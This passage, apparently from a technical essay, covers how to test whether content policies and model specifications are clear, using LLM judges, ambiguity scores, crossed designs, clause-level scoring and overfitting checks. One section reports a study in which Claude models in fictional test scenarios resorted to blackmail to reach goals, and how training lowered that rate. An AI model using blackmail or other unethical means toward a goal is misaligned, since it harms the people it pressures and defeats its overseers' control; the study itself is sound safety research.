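| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

When the scenarios are split more finely by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, all five failed in 9.7% of the high-disagreement scenarios and 0.7% of the low-disagreement ones. These rates don't apply to everyday use, since every scenario was written to create a conflict.

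Zhang and colleagues argue that when every model fails on the same case, the fault is likely in the text. If five models answer in very different ways and none of the answers complies, perhaps no answer could. They found contradictions in the Model Spec, which tells models to assume the user's best intentions and also to avoid risky content. For some requests with a plausible research use, helping seems to break the second principle and refusing the first.

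High disagreement among OpenAI models is a good sign that some model will fail, but once one has failed, it does little to predict whether the others will fail too. Among scenarios where at least one model failed, all five failed in 4.6% of the random scenarios and 6.2% of the high-disagreement ones. Chance could explain that difference, so the table supports a weaker conclusion than the large increase in joint failures suggests.

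Models can also agree with each other and all violate the specification. The OpenAI models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which broke the Model Spec's principle of presenting views from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. In another scenario, they all refused to explain how to build a firearm for self-defense, and all passed, though only some suggested safer alternatives. Zhang and colleagues think the text lacks detail because it doesn't distinguish between these answers, but a policy that only sets a minimum doesn't have to rank the answers that meet it.

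### A fault in the text or a difference between models?

Disagreement among all twelve models is weak evidence about the Model Spec, because only OpenAI trains its models to follow it, and even those models differ in size and training. The three judges provide better evidence, since they read the same text and the same answers. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, well short of full agreement.

Some of this disagreement arises because one judge is stricter than the other. Claude 4 Sonnet failed 48.1% of 5,000 answers and o3 failed 35.5%. If o3 had failed only answers that Claude also failed, the two would have disagreed on 12.6% of all answers. They disagreed on 32.5%, so each judge failed many answers that the other passed.

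One such disagreement concerned a homeschooling curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request. The judge o3 passed it on the grounds that it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it on the grounds that leaving out well-established theories sacrifices factual accuracy. The Model Spec could settle this by stating whether an omission can violate the rule on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the judges' disagreements came from different interpretations, not oversights. This suggests that the text is at fault, although a model's stated reason may not be what produced its label.

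A judge can also give different verdicts on the same rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several members of He's team, tested six judges on a simplified version of the Model Spec with 57 rules. The judges applied each rule to 500 conversations, once on its own and once as part of the full list. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts, nearly all of them more lenient in the full list. In one conversation, an assistant called melatonin generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but none when given all 57.

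If breaking any rule breaks the ruleset, the verdict on the full list should match the strictest verdict from judging each rule separately. The share of conversations with a mismatch rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of this increase comes from the number of rules, since a judge that wrongly flags 1% of conversations under each separate rule will wrongly flag about 44% under at least one of 57. But this can't explain why the same rule got more lenient verdicts when it was part of the full list. He and colleagues tested rules one at a time, so their entropy scores may not apply to complete policies.

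Liao and colleagues then changed the judge and the text separately. Further training reduced one judge's rate of inconsistent verdicts from 71% to 38%. With the original judge, two automatically revised rulesets removed the inconsistency in 18% and 21% of conversations but introduced it in 4%. Both revisions added rules about which rules take priority. The team concludes that both the judge's reasoning and the text contribute to the problem. That seems reasonable, though a judge can learn to cope with a badly written text, and better wording can make up for a weak judge.

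Disagreement therefore identifies cases where a text doesn't produce a stable label with a particular set of readers, but it doesn't by itself show that the text is faulty. The evidence against the text is stronger when several readers can defend opposite labels by citing its words, and when clarifying those words leads the same readers to agree.

The author also needs to know whether the readers hold opposite views or simply can't decide. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask each reader whether a policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case. A reader who answers yes and then no scores 1, no and then yes scores 0, and the same answer to both scores 0.5. If m is the average score:

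disagreement on the case = 4 × m × (1 − m)

If three readers give a case 1 and two give it 0, the entropy is 0.96, all of it from differences between readers. If all five give it 0.5, the entropy is 1, all of it from their own indecision. A yes/no test could miss this indecision, because five undecided readers who allow anything not clearly prohibited would all give the same answer, for an entropy of 0. Clear opposition suggests that a word can be read in two ways, while shared indecision suggests that the policy doesn't address the case or that the readers need more context.

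### Labeling with two wordings

The measures so far compare several readers of one text. Chakrabarti and colleagues, who needed clear policies to train CoPE, compared two wordings of a policy with one automated reader. Chakrabarti and colleagues call this binocular labeling:

1. A person writes a policy, and a language model rewrites it with as many different words as possible but the same meaning. The person corrects awkward phrasing.
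2. An automated labeling tool based on GPT-4 labels the same texts under each version.
3. Reviewers set aside the texts with matching labels and examine only the mismatches. For each one, they keep the label that better fits the original policy.
4. The author revises the policy to clarify whatever caused the mismatches, has the model paraphrase the new version, and repeats the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9.

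F1 normally compares a classifier with reference labels, but here it compares two sets of labels, neither of which has to be correct. Swapping the two sets exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. Suppose two versions of the insult policy each flag 100 of 1,000 messages, and 88 of those are the same. F1 is 0.88, and reviewers have to read only the 24 messages on which the versions disagree, instead of all 1,000. One of the 24 might be "You absolute muppet", which the version that says "state or imply" flags and the version that says "express the view" does not. The policy's author then knows which phrase to work on.

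The saving depends on trusting the 976 matching labels. If the labeling tool treats every insult to a public figure as a violation, it will probably flag "The minister is an idiot" under both wordings, and no reviewer will see the mistake. Reviewing a random sample of the matching messages would help catch such errors.

A policy can also meet the 0.9 threshold while every message of one type remains unresolved. With 100 flags from each version and 91 in common, F1 is 0.91 and 18 messages still have conflicting labels. If the test contains only a dozen messages of friendly banter, all of them could be among those 18. The author should check what kinds of message have conflicting labels before accepting the policy.

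Chakrabarti and colleagues define a deterministic policy as one on which independent human readers reach an F1 of at least 0.9. The loop instead gives one model two wordings, which is not equivalent to using two independent readers. A high score shows that the model's labels don't depend much on the phrasing, but people might still disagree about how to read the policy.

### When readers share a bias

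A low entropy can be misleading if all the readers make the same assumption. To look for a shared assumption, He and colleagues took the conversations in which a model gave opposite verdicts under the Narrow and Broad instructions, and checked which verdict it gave with no instruction. Averaged over the 56 rules, all five models leaned toward the broad reading, although most of them read a few rules narrowly, including one against toxicity and racism.

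This could easily affect the insult policy, whose text permits insults to a daily reader who has never posted. Five judges who follow the policy's purpose rather than its text might all flag such an insult. The entropy of their verdicts would be 0, even though all five would be wrong about what the text requires.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a related problem in legal interpretation. A judge deciding whether work counts as "landscaping" would normally compare several definitions and justify choosing one. A language model may give one definition as if it were a fact, so the reader never learns that others were available. If several models default to the same definition, their agreement partly reflects their training and doesn't show that the policy is clear.

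As one check, the tester reruns the judges on the unanimous cases, first telling them to read the policy narrowly and then broadly. If the label changes, a person checks whether the policy's wording supports both readings, since an instruction to read broadly can also lead a model to a label the text doesn't support.

Another check is to include human readers. Dong and colleagues had people apply 20 university speech policies to 20 real campus controversies, and had language models do the same while playing people with various backgrounds and opinions. The human and simulated rankings of the policies by ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48. Asking a language model to rate a policy's ambiguity directly worked much less well. The simulation was therefore useful for finding policies that might divide people, but not accurate enough to replace human readers. The team also tested it against people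 in only one field.

### Leaving room for judgment on purpose

An author may want to leave a clause open. He et al. give two reasons from legal drafting: legislators who disagree about details can all vote for a law that each interprets differently, and open language can adapt to unforeseen circumstances. Courts and agencies later fill the gaps, and courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide anyone. He et al. argue that vagueness is riskier in rules for AI systems because the training process usually has no comparable institutions.

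Dong and colleagues tested whether ambiguity helps people with opposing views agree. They used simulated readers to score statements from four online public discussions in Taiwan and Austria. More ambiguous statements did not reliably get more support from both sides. In a British experiment where an AI system drafted statements for small groups, participants were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous ones, and opposition hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the drafters' argument, because rating a statement as a member of the public differs from negotiating a law as a legislator, and because the team had no human ambiguity scores for these statements.

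The better reason to leave "contemptible" undefined in an insult policy is to let moderators deal with insults nobody has invented yet. Readers will then disagree about some messages, and an automatic revision that minimizes entropy would remove the flexibility along with the disagreement. Entropy doesn't show whether a gap is deliberate, so the policy's author should mark the clauses left open on purpose before the test and report the results for those clauses separately.

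The author also has to say who decides the open cases. The insult policy already does this for messages with an unclear target by labeling them R, so readers can agree completely that a person should decide. The author could extend R to remarks that are contemptuous on one reasonable interpretation and harmless on another. If five models then all return 0 or all return 1 for such a remark, their low entropy is a warning, because the models are settling a case that the author wanted a person to see.

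## Separating a fault in the specification from a fault in the classifier

When classifiers disagree about a case, the specification may be unclear, or some of them may be misapplying it. A tester can separate these possibilities with a crossed design, in which every classifier applies every version of the specification to the same cases. The tester can then see whether errors depend on the version, the classifier, or a particular combination of the two.

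### Setting up the test

For the insult policy, the versions might be the original, a revision with a clearer rule about implied meaning, and the six examples without any definitions. All of them must specify the same category, or their scores could differ just because they require different labels. The author labels the cases according to her intent before anyone runs a classifier, and the tester scores every version against those labels. This test covers the text as well as the classifier, so failing to convey the author's intent counts as a fault, which it would not in a test of the classifier alone.

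Trained people apply the same versions of the specification as the classifier. Someone who has read the revision can't forget it, so each person should get only one version, assigned at random. Nobody who helped set the reference labels should take part. The tester includes both familiar and novel borderline cases and analyzes them separately. A classifier that has only fitted its training data should lose much more accuracy on the novel cases than people do.

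### A two-by-two example

In an invented example, classifiers X and Y apply the original insult policy and a revision to 100 new borderline messages. Trained people label the same messages. The table shows the number of correct labels, with the people's results averaged for each version of the policy.

| | Original policy | Revised policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | 72 | 88 | 16 |
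| Classifier Y | 57 | 65 | 8 |
| Trained people | 75 | 94 | 19 |

All scores improve with the revision, so the original text had a fault. Y still scores 29 points below the people after the revision, so Y also has a fault that clearer wording didn't fix.

The two classifiers' four scores average 70.5. The policy averages are 64.5 and 76.5, so the choice of policy moves the score 6 points either way. The classifier averages are 80 and 61, which is 9.5 points either way. If these effects simply added up, X would score 74 with the original policy. It scored 72, and the difference is the interaction between policy and classifier:

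interaction = score − policy average − classifier average + overall average = 72 − 64.5 − 80 + 70.5 = −2

The results for individual messages are more informative:

| Who labeled the message correctly | Messages |
|---|---|
| X and Y with both policies | 55 |
| X and Y, but only with the revision | 10 |
| Only X, with both policies | 15 |
| Only X, and only with the revision | 8 |
| X and Y, but only with the original | 2 |
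| Neither, with either policy | 10 |

Ten messages point to a fault in the original text and 15 to a fault in Y. Another eight were classified correctly only with both the revised text and the better classifier, and two that had been right became wrong under the revision. For another ten that neither classifier ever got right, the tester has to look at the people's labels. If people got them right with the revision, X and Y share a fault. If not, both versions may lack the relevant clause, or the reference labels may be wrong.

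Counting each correct label as 1 and each wrong one as 0 gives 400 scores with a variance of 0.208. The variance splits into these parts:

| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Case | 60.3% |
| Classifier and case | 16.1% |
| Policy and case | 15.1% |
| Classifier | 4.3% |
| Policy, classifier and case | 2.2% |
| Policy | 1.7% |
| Policy and classifier | 0.2% |

Each part is an average of squared effects. The policy effect is 0.06 in either direction, so it contributes 0.06² = 0.0036, or 1.7%. The case part is the variance of the messages' average scores. To find the policy-and-case part, the tester halves the difference between each message's average scores under the two policies, then takes the variance of the results across messages.

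The policy's own share looks negligible, even though revising the policy raised the classifiers' average by 12 points. The revision affected only 20 of the 100 messages, so most of its influence appears in the policy-and-case part. The tester should therefore report the effects in points next to the shares.

These shares describe only these 400 answers. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much each source of variation would contribute with other cases or classifiers. It subtracts the variation expected from chance, so the estimate for a small source can be negative. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports such estimates as zero.

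If each combination is run only once, the three-way part also includes random variation between runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which uses language models as judges to compare AI systems, runs each combination three times to separate the two. It also points out that reducing the error from judges responding differently to different systems requires more judges, not more test items. For the same reason, testing a thousand more messages on X and Y wouldn't show whether the revised insult policy helps other classifiers.

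### Crossed tests of safety judges

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark, using several wordings of the same instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. No wording was much stricter overall, but different wordings affected the judges differently, which would not have been visible with only one judge. All the wordings kept the same rubric, so the result doesn't show that the choice of specification matters little.

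In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small commercial models judge records of AI agents' actions against a safety policy or a rewrite of it. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite kept the policy's meaning. The team ran the original prompt three times to measure how often verdicts changed by chance. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a rewrite, but it changed 6.8% when the prompt stayed the same, so most of its changes were due to chance. For the other three models, rewrites changed between 3.5% and 7.6% of verdicts beyond the chance rate. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy was usually the most disruptive edit, changing up to 9.1% of verdicts.

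For any two models, the sets of affected cases overlapped by less than 20%. If a few bad rewrites or unclear cases were responsible, the models should have changed their verdicts on the same cases more often, although chance changes also reduce the overlap. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewrites of the first policy and the most sensitive to rewrites of another, so a stability score describes how a model handles a particular policy.

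Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. This effect is several times that of any harmless rewrite, so Weng and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that the models react about equally strongly to harmless rewrites and real changes.

### From results to diagnoses

| Pattern of results | Likely fault | Next check |
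|---|---|---|
| High score on a random split, but a Policy Shift Score near zero | The classifier learned one boundary and doesn't use the policy | Run the same cases without the policy |
| Experts agree with each other and with the reference labels, but models don't | The classifiers | Score each clause separately |
| Everyone disagrees, people and models alike | The policy text | Clarify the disputed clause and see whether the readers converge |
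| Models agree with each other against the experts | A bias the models share, or expert knowledge missing from the text | Give the text to new readers with no other guidance |
| People and models agree with each other, but not with the reference labels | The labels, or an intention the author never wrote down | Have the author rule again without seeing the other labels |
| People do well on all cases, but models only on familiar ones | The classifiers fitted their training data or the policy's examples | Measure the generalization gap |
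| A revision helps one classifier, but no other classifier and no people | The revision suits that classifier's quirks | Try the revision on more classifiers |
| People and models both do worse on cases collected later | The policy text fits its old test cases, or the new cases are harder | Compare the old and new versions on the later cases |

Several faults can occur together, as in the two-by-two example, so the table works best when applied to one kind of case at a time.

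Agreement among models against the experts is the easiest pattern to misread, because people tend to side with the experts. New readers can help locate the fault by labeling the cases from the specification's text alone. If they reach the experts' label, the models probably share a fault. If they agree with the models, the experts may be relying on something outside the specification. The labels may also measure something other than whether the specification applies. *CourtGuard* (2026) changed some benchmark labels because they contradicted the policy its classifier had to apply. One of its test sets, with 50 items, was built around whether an attack makes a model comply with a harmful request, not whether a text violates a policy.

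### Scoring each clause

A wrong label doesn't show which part of the policy the classifier got wrong. Clause-level scoring breaks the policy into yes/no questions and compares the classifier's answer to each with a reference answer. The insult policy needs three:

1. Does the message state or imply that a person is stupid, worthless or contemptible?
2. Has that person posted in the conversation?
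3. Is the writer repeating someone else's insult in order to report it or object to it?

The label is 1 if the answers are yes, yes and no. It is R if the message contains an insult but the conversation doesn't show whom it is about. For "Dana called Lee a halfwit, and she should apologize," the correct answers are yes, yes and yes, so the label should be 0. A classifier that answers no to the last question returns 1, so the tester knows it misapplied the exclusion for repeated insults. If every answer is correct but the label isn't what the author intended, the policy's logic is wrong or a clause is missing.

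This also finds errors in cases where the label is correct. A classifier might return 0 for "The mayor is a clown" because it doesn't classify "clown" as an insult. The label is correct, but only because the mayor hasn't posted in the thread. If the mayor had posted, the same mistake would produce a wrong label.

*Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering* (Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, developed at LinkedIn. The spam policy had 17 themes, such as gambling and cryptocurrency. A fine-tuned language model first answered whether a post promoted or sold illegal or regulated goods. It answered a question about each theme only if the first answer was yes, and a yes to any theme question made the post spam.

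They compared this system with ordinary classifiers built on the same models, with each set to 95% precision. The system raised recall on spam from 41.4% to 48.2%. On themes missing from the training data, it raised recall from 11.4% to 33.7%. But the ordinary classifiers never received the policy, so the gain may come from putting the policy into words rather than from splitting it up. A comparison with a model that reads the whole policy would separate these two explanations.

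An average score can hide differences between themes. For one version of the system, precision on the new theme of fabricated items was 100% and recall was 27%, so a lower threshold might help. On human body parts, precision was 33% and recall was 21%, so the model missed most violations and raised many false alarms. The question may be badly worded, or the model may not understand it. To find out which, the tester can give the question to people, or apply the crossed design to this single clause by rewording the question and running it on several models.

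Splitting a policy into separate questions can also lose the connection between its parts. Mullick and colleagues identified hate speech by asking whether a post contained hateful speech and, separately, whether it mentioned a trait such as race. A post could do both without attacking anyone for their race. Similarly, "Dana, the mayor is a clown" contains an insult and mentions a participant, but the insult is aimed at the mayor, so question 2 asks about the person insulted.

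Errors can also add up. If a classifier answers each of the three insult questions correctly 95% of the time, independently, it gets all three right on only 86% of violations. False alarms add up across the 17 themes, because any one theme is enough for a violation. A 1% false-alarm rate on each theme would wrongly flag about 16% of the permitted posts that reach the theme questions. A classifier may also answer a question differently when it is asked alone than when it is part of the full policy, as Liao and colleagues found for the rules of the Model Spec. The tester should therefore check that the combined answers match the labels the classifier gives when it reads the whole policy.

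In *Asking for It* (2025), Samory, Pamfile and colleagues present a question-answering method for identifying the exact community rule a comment breaks. They report that their models did worse on communities and rules absent from the training data, but still better than earlier methods. Naming the broken rule is less precise than scoring each condition within it, but it shows the specification's author which rule to examine.

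### Definitions, examples, or both

The crossed design can also compare kinds of specification. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) kept the model and test messages fixed and varied the prompt's contents. Most of their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B to classify messages as harmful or benign, counting toxicity, spam and negative sentiment as harmful. With 192 labeled examples, adding definitions raised F1 from 91.8 to 93.4, mainly by reducing false alarms.

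To simulate a new category, Zhang and colleagues removed all toxic messages from the examples in the prompt. The model still detected over 98% of toxic test messages once the prompt had enough examples of other kinds of messages. Adding a definition of toxicity helped when there were few examples but made little difference with 16 or more. These results are weak evidence about novel categories, because the model had already learned the everyday concept of toxicity, which gave the right answer here.

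They also reversed a category by declaring toxic messages benign, so applying the everyday concept now gave the wrong answer. One or two relabeled toxic messages were enough when the prompt contained few other examples, but they worked less well as examples of spam and negative sentiment were added. A written redefinition with no toxic examples worked better than one relabeled example with no redefinition. With both the redefinition and eight relabeled messages, the model permitted about 99% of toxic messages despite 128 other examples. F1 on spam and negative sentiment held steady or improved slightly, so the model hadn't started permitting everything. An author whose category departs from ordinary usage should therefore state the difference and include several examples of it.

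Adding a written reason to each example may also help. On posts from the social network Mastodon, this raised F1 from 77.0 to 87.5 and cut the false-positive rate from 22.4% to 1.9%, though recall fell from 83.6% to 80.0%. The new prompt also led the model to write its own reason before each label, which may explain some of the gain.

### Training on a written specification

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a related comparison from Anthropic, though it concerns how a model behaves rather than how it labels messages. The tests put Claude models in fictional situations where they could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 demonstrations of an assistant declining very similar opportunities lowered the rate of misaligned behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the demonstrations also discussed ethics and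 values, the rate fell to about 3%.

The team then trained the model on conversations in which it advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted this advice, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution. This training lowered the rate to about 1% with 3 million tokens of text, while demonstrations that resembled the test needed about 85 million for the same result. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. The constitution therefore seems to have improved the demonstrations a great deal, although the rewriting may also have improved the advice in ways unrelated to the constitution.

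In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This test had a different starting point, so the result doesn't show whether documents work better than demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues found that combining the two was most effective. They also report that training on situations like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on held-out measures.

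### When the policy text overfits

A written policy can have the same problem even if nobody trains a model on it. In 2023, OpenAI described a procedure in which experts label a small set of examples and GPT-4 labels the same examples using the policy. The experts examine the disagreements, clarify the policy and repeat the process. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) also recommends its policy-conditioned model partly because developers can easily revise a policy repeatedly to improve performance. Repeated revision is a good way to find unclear wording, but the policy gradually encodes the labeled set.

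Suppose the test set contains "You absolute muppet. See you at eight," with label 0, and the classifier labels it 1. The author could correct the error by adding to the specification that name-calling doesn't count when the message mentions a plan to meet. The score would go up, but the specification would then permit "You're worthless. See you in court." A clause about what the words imply between friends would correct the label on the first message without permitting the second.

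Even picking the highest-scoring of several finished wordings can inflate the score. Suppose an author tries 20 equally good versions on 200 messages. The versions differ on only 40 of the messages, and each version has an independent 50% chance of getting each of those right. The best of the 20 will typically score about 3 percentage points above the average, though it is no better than the others. The inflation is usually larger when the author can read the errors and write a clause for each one.

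The basic remedy is a final test set that the author never sees and the tester uses only once. If new cases are hard to obtain, the tester can reuse a set a few times but reveal only whether a revision beat the previous version by a margin fixed in advance. Each result still gives the author some information, so the tester also needs to limit the number of uses. Once the set reaches that limit, the tester can add it to the development cases and collect a new one.

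The strongest check uses messages collected after the author has stopped editing the policy. These messages may be harder, so a lower score doesn't prove overfitting, and the tester should run the original policy on them too. Suppose the original scores 76% on the development set and 74% on the new messages, while the revision scores 93% and 78%. The revision's lead shrinks from 17 points to 4, so most of it was specific to the development set. If people who apply both versions show the same pattern in their scores, the fault is in the policy and not in how one classifier processes it.

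### Confidence intervals for related cases

Many of these tests use several variants of one case, such as edited messages or one message under several policies. A classifier that misunderstands the original will probably get several variants wrong, so they contain less information than the same number of unrelated cases. If each message has m variants, and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same message, then:

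corrected standard error = ordinary standard error × √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a test has 50 messages with six variants each, and accuracy is 80%. Treating the variants as 300 independent cases gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval of about 75% to 85%. If ρ, the correlation between results on variants of the same message, is 0.5, the standard error is 4.3 points and the interval is about 72% to 88%. A six-point gain between two separate tests of this kind could easily be due to chance.

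The correlation can also be negative. A classifier that always gives both messages in a minimal pair the same label gets exactly one of them right, so its accuracy is 50% whichever pairs the tester samples, and the ordinary formula would overstate the uncertainty. To compare two policies on the same messages, the tester should first compute the difference between the policies for each group made up of a message and its variants, because much of the variation between messages then cancels out.

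A tester can avoid estimating ρ by using a clustered bootstrap. The tester draws 50 messages at random from the original 50, with replacement, keeps all the variants of each message drawn, and computes the score. After repeating this thousands of times (Weng and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions), the tester takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. For the Policy Shift Score of Song and colleagues, all nine flip pairs from an image must likewise be drawn together, because they may come from only six answers.

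Resampling messages doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of classifier or wording. In two of Messing's applications, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for these choices. For the safety benchmark, he calculated that using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Running every available combination, at 120 times the cost, would reduce it only slightly further.

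Versions of a policy can be related too. A tester who combines six definitions with six sets of examples gets 36 policies but still has only six definitions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) similarly crossed two sets of six to make 36 prompts. Treating them as unrelated gave a reliability of 0.629 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the correct analysis gave 0.257.
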